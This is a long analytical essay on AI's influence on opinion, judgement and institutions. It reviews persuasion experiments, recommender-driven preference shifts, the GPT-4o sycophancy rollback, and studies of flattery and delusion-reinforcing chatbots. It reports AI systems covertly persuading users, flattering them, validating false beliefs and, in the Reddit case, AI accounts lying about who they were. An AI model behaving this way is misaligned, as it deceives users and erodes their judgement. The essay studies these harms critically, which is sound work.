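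Covert persuasion failed partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had picked the topic because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the message. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw the message.

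That doesn't explain the whole gap. On the combined measure, the estimated effect on people who got the message was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often, but their views moved no further. The messages themselves were weak. The sentences that named basic income came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, against 212 in the open one, and a passing remark in a chat about rent is too short to include 37 factual claims.

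Timing must also account for some of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but they measured the covert messages' effect when many of those messages were days or weeks old. If the open effect faded as GPT-4o's did in 2025, about 8 of the 21 points would be left after a month, which is still much more than 1.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train its model to persuade, or have it bring up politics more freely, though users would then be more likely to notice.

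### Adding up the influence

The field experiment shows why the earlier formula, people reached (*N*) times average effect (*e*), needs another term. Many users never see the message, so *e* should cover only those who do, and the total also depends on their share of all users (*s*):

*total influence* = *N* × *s* × *e*

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users. Covert persuasion that shifts opinion by 1 point across all of them would change 100,000 minds. If 1% of users had an open conversation with a 21-point effect, that would change 21,000. Covert persuasion has a weaker effect on each person in this example, but it changes almost five times as many minds because it reaches every user.

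The 1 point from the field experiment is already an average over the whole group, including the people who never saw the message. In the formula, it corresponds to a 60% share who saw the message and an effect of about 1.7 points on them. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval running from 160,000 people changing their minds in the wrong direction to 370,000 in the right one.

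Open persuasion would catch up if just under 5% of users had such a conversation. For comparison, Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that put elections or voting at about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. The share of users who ever discuss an election must be higher, since each user has many conversations. But to count towards the 5%, they would also have to be talking to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds.

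Covert persuasion could continue for years, which might make up for its weak effect. The weekly surveys in the field experiment showed no clear sign that the effect was growing, but they covered only eight weeks.

### Looking for effects in the world

If AI can out-argue champion debaters, its influence should be visible by now. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for real-world effects and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. Tadepalli would have expected AI persuasion to produce a late swing to the Republicans, but polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

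The polling argument is weak because the polls would already have reflected any votes the ads had won, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a real one-point effect. AI-generated ads also lack the conversation that the experiments found so powerful.

Tadepalli's better evidence comes from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept chatting for an hour or more. If a campaign texted 10 million people with the same results, 17,000 to 34,000 would chat for that long. Even with a 21-point effect, it would win over only about 3,600 to 7,100 of them.

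Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the same point in general terms. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is cheaper, but not drastically so, because campaigns still have to pay to get people to read the arguments, even if the arguments themselves cost almost nothing.

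Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign propaganda that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report dates from 2024, so it is old evidence about what a propagandist could do now.

There is at least one troubling case on the other side. OpenAI paid people to rate GPT-4o's arguments against those of users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich later used the model to post secretly on the forum itself, where its accounts reached the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. The accounts did this partly by lying about who they were, and one claimed to be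 a victim of rape. Ethical experiments can't use such methods, so they may understate what an unscrupulous persuader could do.

Users come to the forum to hear the other side, which also solves the problem of getting their attention. The forum is therefore consistent with Simon's view. Linch, too, gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments, and puts AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, between that of an average person and an average professional.

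Nobody has shown that AI persuasion has changed the result of an election. The evidence is good enough to rule out AI that can persuade most voters of anything, but an effect of about a percentage point would be very hard to detect, so we can't rule out that AI occasionally decides a close race.

### How much capability matters

Capability does make a difference, at least for persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues held post-training constant, models with more training compute were reliably more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign ads. In their first experiment, a video advocating cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants raised support by 13.5 points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3. An earlier study with an older model had found no significant difference between AI and ads.

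Chen and colleagues attribute this to general gains in capability, but their evidence can't separate capability from post-training, which had also changed. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of their four models on most measures, even though it had scored roughly twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a hard test of expert knowledge. Small models also write much faster than people but moved opinion less than large ones, so speed isn't a full explanation either. Presumably the small models' messages had less content or were less well written.

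The evidence is much stronger for the weaker claim, that influence needs no great capability. A model that fits on a laptop moved opinion by about 6 points without any special training in persuasion, which is more than random members of the public managed in 2026, though the two studies aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4o, which was far behind the frontier by 2026, could talk people into conspiracy theories. However, these systems could all hold a sensible conversation, so they were not crude by the standards of a few years earlier. The experiments show that modest systems can influence people, but not that they have done serious harm, because a temporary shift on a survey scale isn't serious harm.

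The third claim, which the experiments support best, was that differences in use account for more of the harm than differences in capability. Suppose again that 1% of 10 million users have an open conversation and 21,000 change their minds. In the 2025 experiments, ten times more training compute added 1.6 points to an average effect of about 9, an increase of roughly a sixth. A similar proportional increase here would raise the number who change their minds to about 24,500. Doubling the share of users who have the conversation would raise it to 42,000 with the same model.

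However, greater capability can still increase use. People choose the better product, and they may also tell it more and ask its advice more often. A more capable assistant might also be better at finding natural openings for a political argument without making anyone suspicious. Difficulty doing this was one of the things that limited the covert chatbot. None of these experiments measured how much a better model would increase exposure in these ways, so they probably understate the effect of capability.

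## How AI changes habits and judgement

Persuasion is an attempt to change somebody's mind about a particular question. AI can also change how people make up their minds in general, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. An early example involved a program with almost no abilities.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for words on a list, picked the one with the highest rank, and applied a rule attached to it. For example, a rule could take "unhappy" from "I am unhappy" and put it into a ready-made question about how long the person had been unhappy. If ELIZA found no word on its list, it asked the person to go on or returned to something they had mentioned earlier. The role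 of therapist suited the program because a therapist can answer a question with another question and doesn't need to know anything about the world.

People confided in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple conversational program. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Alarmed, he concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could produce delusional thinking in normal people. In a book ten years later, he accepted that AI might be possible but argued that people should never let computers make important decisions, however capable they became, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

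ELIZA is good evidence that some people will trust a system with almost no capability. It is not evidence of serious harm, because Weizenbaum reported anecdotes, few people used the program, and it gave no advice that anyone could follow.

### Feeds that change what people want

Billions of people use social media feeds ranked by recommenders, systems that predict which posts a person will click on, like, comment on or keep watching, and put those first. One worry is that this gives people too much of what they want. Another, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), is that a recommender can increase engagement by changing what people want.

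Suppose a woman watches cooking videos for 6 minutes a visit and political rants for 4. A recommender that maximises viewing only on the next visit will show her cooking, and over ten visits she will watch for 60 minutes. But suppose three visits of rants would make her angry enough to watch them for 9 minutes a visit from then on. A recommender trained to maximise her total viewing over the ten visits would show her rants from the start, because she would then watch for 75 minutes (3 × 4 + 7 × 9). This can happen without anyone at the company wanting her to be angry, because the recommender is trained only to increase the minutes she watches, with no penalty for changing her.

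*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds Russell's point that a recommender has a related incentive to make its users more predictable, since this improves its predictions.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' tastes towards a single point. One optimised only for the next choice had a similar but weaker effect. The simulated users followed a mathematical model of how tastes change, so the result shows that the incentive exists but not how much it affects real people. According to the paper, nobody had measured that effect at the time.

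Evidence from real users shows that engagement is a poor measure of what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Twitter's ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking had chosen for them. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown users more posts they already agreed with.

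### Experiments on real feeds

The largest experiments took place during the 2020 American election, when Meta let academics change the feeds of people who had agreed to take part. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first one. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes a second experiment by Guess's team, which removed reshared posts from Facebook. People then knew less about the news, because more reshared posts came from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones, but their attitudes again did not change significantly.

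Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested the idea of the echo chamber in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) by cutting the share of posts from politically like-minded sources to 36%, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of people's attitudes changed detectably.

Many people took these results to mean that feeds don't affect politics. Cunningham (2023) complained that discussions of the experiments kept saying "no effect" when they should have said "no effect above a certain size". Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* adds that people's views on important matters are stable, so changing one source of information for a few months while the others stay the same will often have no measurable effect.

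Later experiments did find effects. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Hostility between American parties had changed by about as much over three years. People also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but this effect had worn off by the final survey.

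*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Some raised posts that showed curiosity or compassion, others showed posts that both parties would value, and one added reliable news. On average, they narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a calmer feed does not always reduce use. However, users also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

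In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used X's own settings to switch people between its newest-first and ranked feeds. Switching from the newest-first feed to the ranked one made people's views on policy and current events more conservative. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching from the ranked feed to the newest-first one did not change people's views.

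| Experiment | Platform | People | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, newest first | Facebook, Instagram | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Guess's team, no reshares (Princeton SPIA) | Facebook | About 23,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
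| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Ranking on: 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Ranking off: none |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | 9,386 | 6 months | 0.03 standard deviations less polarised |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile, and a shift of 0.03 to about the 51st. Nyhan's team could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more, so their experiment could easily have missed one as small as Stray's. The old and new results therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest.

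The difference between switching X's ranking on and off may also explain some of the earlier null results. While the ranking was on, people began to follow conservative activists it had shown them, and they would have kept seeing those activists' posts in a newest-first feed. The 2020 experiments mostly took the ranking away from people who had used it for years, by which time much of its effect may already have happened. People who had chosen the newest-first feed may also have been easier to influence for some other reason. Gauthier's team adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but couldn't adjust for personality.

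If the first explanation is right, turning off a system may not undo its effects. These effects are small, though, and neither Gauthier's experiment on X nor the earlier ones at Meta found that a platform's own ranking made people more hostile to the other party.

### How approval turns into flattery

Unlike a feed, which chooses among things other people have written, a chatbot writes its own replies, and its developer can train it on whether users liked them. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer gives it examples of good answers to imitate. The model then writes answers to many questions, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some of these signals come from people, who compare two answers or click a thumbs-up button. If people like agreement slightly more than they should, agreement raises the score and training produces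 more of it, which makes the model sycophantic.

The balance between signals can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for correctness and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6 if correctness counts for 80% of the total and approval for the rest, but loses by 7.2 to 6.4 if correctness counts for only 60%.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept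 sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

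The GPT-4o case is an unusually clear example of post-training changing a model's behaviour independently of its capability. GPT-4o became much more sycophantic and then much less so within about five days, and neither change required a more powerful model. Wide use added to the danger, because one company's mistake reached a large share of the world's chatbot users over a weekend. OpenAI's central control of the model also let it reverse the mistake almost as quickly. The reversal was helped by loud complaints from users, who found the flattery obvious. A milder version that pleased users without embarrassing them might have remained in place.

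### What flattery does to judgement

Milder sycophancy was already common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, all from writers whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

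Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how sycophantic replies affect users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. After a sycophantic reply, people felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively.

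The smaller figures for real quarrels are more realistic. They compare a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one, so part of the difference may come from the second chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. The experiments also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, and someone who is angry then may still apologise later.

Giving the replies a cold, machine-like tone did not help, and neither did telling people that they came from an AI. Dan Jurafsky, a linguist and computer scientist on the team, told Stanford University (2026) that users already know that models flatter them. People nevertheless trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more eager to use that chatbot again, so a company that removes the flattery may lose customers to competitors that keep it.

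For a few people the consequences are much worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of users whose conversations had fed delusions. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. They often restated and extended what the user had just said, then called the user unique. One message described a user's idea as the kind that becomes worth billions. The chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence that users raised against their own ideas. The cases were selected for being extreme, so they show how a spiral develops but not how common spirals are.

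### One and a half million conversations

The best evidence on how often conversations with AI could disempower people comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could disempower the user by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements with the AI's, or leading them to act against their own values. As an example of the last, someone who loves a forest might ask an AI to write their comment on a plan to clear it, and send a comment that doesn't say what they think.

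To protect users' privacy, models rather than people read the conversations. A small version of Claude discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger version rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. It rated the risk of Claude distorting the user's beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two risks were rarer. Moderate or severe cases accounted for about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

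The researchers stress that the potential for harm doesn't always lead to harm, just as a patient who relies on a doctor's judgement could be misled but usually isn't. So they also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting what they had done. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions that weren't true to their values in 0.018%. These rates are small, but for a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, they come to 48,000 and 18,000 conversations.

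When Claude reinforced a false belief, the user had usually brought it to the conversation, asked whether it was true, and built on it when Claude agreed. Some users came to believe in elaborate plots against them, and Claude told them that everyday events such as technical glitches were proof. Others asked Claude to write every message they sent to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait before replying. A few later wrote that they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

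Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They disliked conversations where they had come to regret an action, but not those where they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. User approval is therefore a poor safeguard against this kind of harm. A scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did somewhat better, neither encouraging nor discouraging disempowering answers.

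The rates are rough estimates. The larger model's ratings came within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers also examined each conversation separately and could not see what users did afterwards, so the true amount of harm may be higher. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, though the results are not flattering to the company.

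In a separate sample of 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. More capable Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' trust had changed. Better models might produce such a trend by themselves, because users with fewer simple errors to complain about would leave a larger share of their ratings on personal conversations.

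### Skill, effort and sameness

Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowerment in itself. Few people can navigate by the stars now, and with satellite navigation they rarely need to. The loss matters when the tool that replaced the skill is unavailable or wrong, or when the skill was part of thinking for oneself.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), a study of 758 management consultants, shows both the benefit and the danger of using AI. On tasks that GPT-4 could do well, consultants who used it finished 12% more work, about 25% faster, and graders rated their work much more highly. On a task chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those who worked alone. Their mistake was to trust an answer they could have checked. A current model might well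 solve that task, but people could make the same mistake with a better model on a harder problem.

For students, the design of an AI assistant seems to matter more than its ability. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different help with mathematics. Compared with students who never had AI, those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A third group, whose chatbot used the same model but was instructed to give hints rather than answers, did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who never had AI. In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a well-taught class.

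Some students guard against chatbots' sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with such chatbots, two participants said they always asked for alternatives or for the weaknesses of their own ideas. Another thought chatbots could explain things better than instructors and dismissed their errors, saying "if it is wrong, it is wrong".

Experts can lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before it was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain the drop. If the AI caused it, the doctors had become worse within months at something they had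 done for years. Patients examined with the AI might still be better off.

Homogenisation is harder to notice because each user's work may improve. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone. Each writer who wants a better story has a reason to use AI, but if they all do, readers get less variety. People who rely on the same assistant for judgements may also share its errors.

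Relying on AI can also improve judgement. In Costello and colleagues' debunking conversations, people whose belief in a conspiracy theory weakened had relied on an AI for their facts and were better informed as a result.

### Assistants that act

So far, users have had to act on an AI's advice themselves. Someone who asks Claude what to write to an ex-partner still has to copy the message and press send, and might reconsider first. A personal agent can send the message itself. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. According to the broadcaster CNA, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, within a month and a half.

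An agent can change what people do without changing what they believe. If it always books the same airline or answers some friends sooner than others, its owner's life changes a little each time, and the owner may never form an opinion about it. Covert persuasion failed in the eight-week field experiment largely because the subject seldom came up in conversation. An agent doesn't depend on the subject coming up, because it can influence its owner through the way it carries out tasks it has already been given.

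If 10 million people each gave an agent one task a day, and the agents' actions misrepresented their users' values as often as actions prompted by conversations with Claude did, there would be 1,800 cases a day. The real rate could be lower, because tasks such as booking a table involve few values, or higher, because users would not see every message before the agent sent it. If agents asked for approval before important actions, users would again make the final decision, though people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

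### What grows with capability and what grows with use

How much AI homogenises writing depends most on how many writers use the same assistant. If 10% of writers use it, both writers use it in only 1% of pairs, but if 50% use it, both do in 25% of pairs. A fivefold increase in use therefore means a twenty-five-fold increase in the number of pairs whose work the assistant could make more alike. Competition would reduce this effect if rival assistants differed. If the 50% were split evenly between two quite different assistants, the share of pairs using the same one would fall from 25% to 12.5%.

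The political effects of feeds also depend more on how many people they reach than on how capable the AI is. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations is trivial for one person but might matter across a whole electorate. More capable AI has so far been part of the remedy, since Piccardi's and Stray's teams both needed language models to find the posts they moved.

Sycophancy depends mainly on post-training, but capability could also affect it. A more capable model might be more sycophantic if it finds praise that its user believes, or less sycophantic if it recognises when the user is wrong. The evidence doesn't yet show which effect is stronger.

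Capability matters most for reliance. People are unlikely to stop practising a skill because of a tool that fails half the time, or to give an error-prone agent access to their bank account. A more accurate tool can also let more errors through if its users check it less. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong and its user catches nine in ten of those errors. Then 1% of its answers contain unnoticed errors. If a better assistant gets only 2% wrong, but the user trusts it more and catches only one error in five, that share rises to 1.6%. With an assistant that was wrong once in a thousand answers, the share would be only 0.1% even if the user checked nothing, but by then the user might no longer be able to check.

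## How AI changes institutions

Flattery and lost skills mostly harm the people who use an AI assistant. AI can also harm institutions, even when people use it well. If 50,000 residents each use a chatbot to write a polite, accurate letter to the same planning office, the office may be unable to answer them all.

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, build their argument on cases like this. They describe an institution as a loop with three stages. People make demands by voting, commenting, suing or protesting. Officials and judges process these demands under the institution's rules. The institution then reports its decisions, which people can contest and which affect their next demands.

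The argument assumes that every AI model does what its developers and users intend, and that AI helps people with their work without replacing them. It therefore doesn't depend on an AI takeover or on a state that no longer needs its citizens. The damage occurs because AI can produce text, images and decisions with almost no human effort, while people still need time to read, check and explain them.

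### Six ways to break the loop

Bureaucracies are the simplest case. Writing an appeal used to take an evening, which kept the number of appeals within what officials could handle. AI makes appeals faster to write but not to review, and agencies often have a legal duty to deal with whatever they receive. Each sender gains by sending more, which slows the process for everyone. After the 2020 American election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections. That took many people working without AI, but one person could now use AI to send as many requests.

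The same imbalance affects public debate. In January 2024, automated phone calls using a clone of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them to "save" their vote for November. The calls were cheap to make, but tracing them took a multistate investigation. A fake can waste journalists' and officials' time even if it fools nobody. When posts arrive faster than people can check them, platforms rely more on automated ranking, which favours whatever gets attention.

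AI can also make official decisions harder to challenge. A court can cross-examine an official about why she refused someone a benefit, but it can't reliably do this with a model, because the explanation a model generates may not reflect how it reached its answer. A model may also be used to decide millions of cases, too many for anyone to review, and its owner may keep its workings secret. Human officials can be opaque too, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think courts and auditors can't cope with this combination.

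Most governments can't train a frontier model, so they have to rent one from a supplier that could cut them off. The model also comes with its developer's rules about what it may say and should refuse. A ministry that asks it for policy advice adopts those rules, even though the people who wrote them were not elected.

The last two failures affect what citizens believe before they make any demands. If most people consult the same few models, their views may converge because the models give similar answers, regardless of the evidence. A model's bias is harder for rivals to challenge than a newspaper's public error because it appears in millions of private conversations. Alternatively, each assistant may adapt to its user and reinforce the views that person already has.

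Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think a model could increase both agreement and polarisation, by being moderate with most people and agreeable with those who hold strong views. This is possible but hard to test, because more agreement and more polarisation would both seem to confirm it. They also cite an experiment with 900 people in which access to personal information made GPT-4 much more persuasive. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' far larger experiments, personalisation increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average.

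### An agency with 50,000 comments

Suppose an agency can read 1,000 public comments a month and receives 50,000 plausible ones about a proposed rule. Individuals wrote 1,000 of them, and a campaign used AI to write the other 49,000, each in different words. The agency's options include filtering, fees and sorting, and the figures for these are illustrative.

| Response | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
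| Read everything | The work takes 50 months, or one month with 50 times the staff | Delay or a huge wage bill |
| Read 1,000 at random | Staff see about 20 of the individuals' comments | Nobody reads the other 980 |
| Filter out AI text | A filter that catches 95% of the campaign's comments and wrongly rejects 5% of the individuals' leaves 3,400 | 50 people lose their say, and 3.4 months of work remain |
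| Charge $10 a comment | The whole flood would cost the campaign $490,000 | If 40% of individuals give up, 400 people lose their say |
| Sort with AI | Staff read one example of each of perhaps 300 arguments | Nobody notices the points the system misses |
| Ignore the comments | The rule goes ahead on time | The consultation is a sham |

A stricter filter could reduce the comments to a manageable number. If it caught 99.5% of the campaign's comments but rejected 20% of the individuals', 1,045 would be left, and the filter would have excluded 200 people. Some of them might only have used AI to correct their English. Even with the fee, a campaign could pay $10,000 to submit 1,000 comments and outnumber the 600 individuals who paid.

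Sorting comments with AI is probably the best choice if the agency wants arguments, because 49,000 versions of the same argument give it only one to consider. Sorting doesn't show how many people support the rule. To find that out, the agency would have to check identities and accept one comment per person, which would deter people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as employees of a company the rule would affect.

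The harm from filtering out AI-written comments also depends on who sent them. If 50,000 citizens had each used AI to express their own view, a filter would exclude people the agency is supposed to hear.

Much cruder tools have produced floods like this. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to send 1,001 comments to a federal consultation on health coverage in Idaho. They made up more than half of all comments until he withdrew them. People who tried to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance.

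### What 101 voters lose by asking the same source

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues support their worry about shared beliefs with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of the chances of getting 51, 52 and so on up to 101 correct votes:

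*P* = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 51 to 101

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. The answer is about 98%. On average about 61 voters are right, and that number rarely falls below 51.

If all 101 follow one AI assistant that is also right 60% of the time, they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 60% of the time. If some follow the assistant and the rest judge independently, the majority's accuracy is in between, but it falls quickly as more people follow the assistant.

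| Voters who follow the assistant | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 30 | 61% |
| 51 or more | 60% |

If 20 of the 101 voters follow the assistant, the majority is almost certain to be right when the assistant is right. When the assistant is wrong, the other 81 voters have to cast at least 51 correct votes, which happens only about a third of the time. Competition between assistants helps surprisingly little. If a third of the voters followed each of three assistants with independent errors, the majority would be right about 65% of the time.

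A more accurate assistant would help more. If it were right 90% of the time and everyone followed it, each voter would be right far more often than before, but the majority would be right less often than a majority of 101 independent voters. An assistant that was right 99% of the time would be right more often than that independent majority. It would also be a great improvement if each voter were right only 40% of the time, because an independent majority would then be wrong about 98% of the time.

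Real voters were never independent, because they read the same newspapers and talk to each other. Judging AI's effect therefore requires comparing the errors they share now with the errors they would share with AI, and nobody has measured the difference. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. It can help explain whether voters will correctly judge which party caused a recession, but not how much they should care about it.

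### Hartzog and Silbey's "death sentence"

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think institutions could defend themselves with better safeguards. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, are much more pessimistic. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions" because of how they are designed. They use "institution" to mean the shared rules and habits behind an organisation, such as the law behind a court or journalism behind a newspaper.

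Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages institutions in three ways. First, it weakens expertise, because staff who hand work to AI get less practice and pass less knowledge on to newcomers. Second, it cuts deliberation short by hiding rules inside software, where people have fewer chances to question them. Their example of what could be lost is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who refused to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a false alarm. Third, AI isolates people who would otherwise learn from and argue with colleagues. In a survey they cite, 42% of workers who received sloppy AI-generated work from a colleague considered that person less trustworthy afterwards.

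The argument is most convincing where the state uses AI to make decisions about individuals. Hartzog and Silbey cite the Dutch benefits scandal, in which about 30,000 parents faced false accusations of fraud after an automated system flagged them, and had little means of defending themselves. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. The system was primitive by today's standards, so the scandal is good evidence that AI can do serious institutional harm without being very capable. But the harm also came from officials who trusted the software and a harsh law that made parents repay large sums over small errors.

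The general argument is weaker. Hartzog and Silbey hold that AI damages expertise when it is right, because people lose skills, and also when it is wrong, because someone has to fix the mistakes. Both can happen, but Hartzog and Silbey don't estimate the size of the losses, so they can't show that the losses outweigh the benefits of correct answers. They also say that AI can only draw on the past and rarely produces truly original ideas, which is hard to reconcile with its recent discoveries in mathematics.

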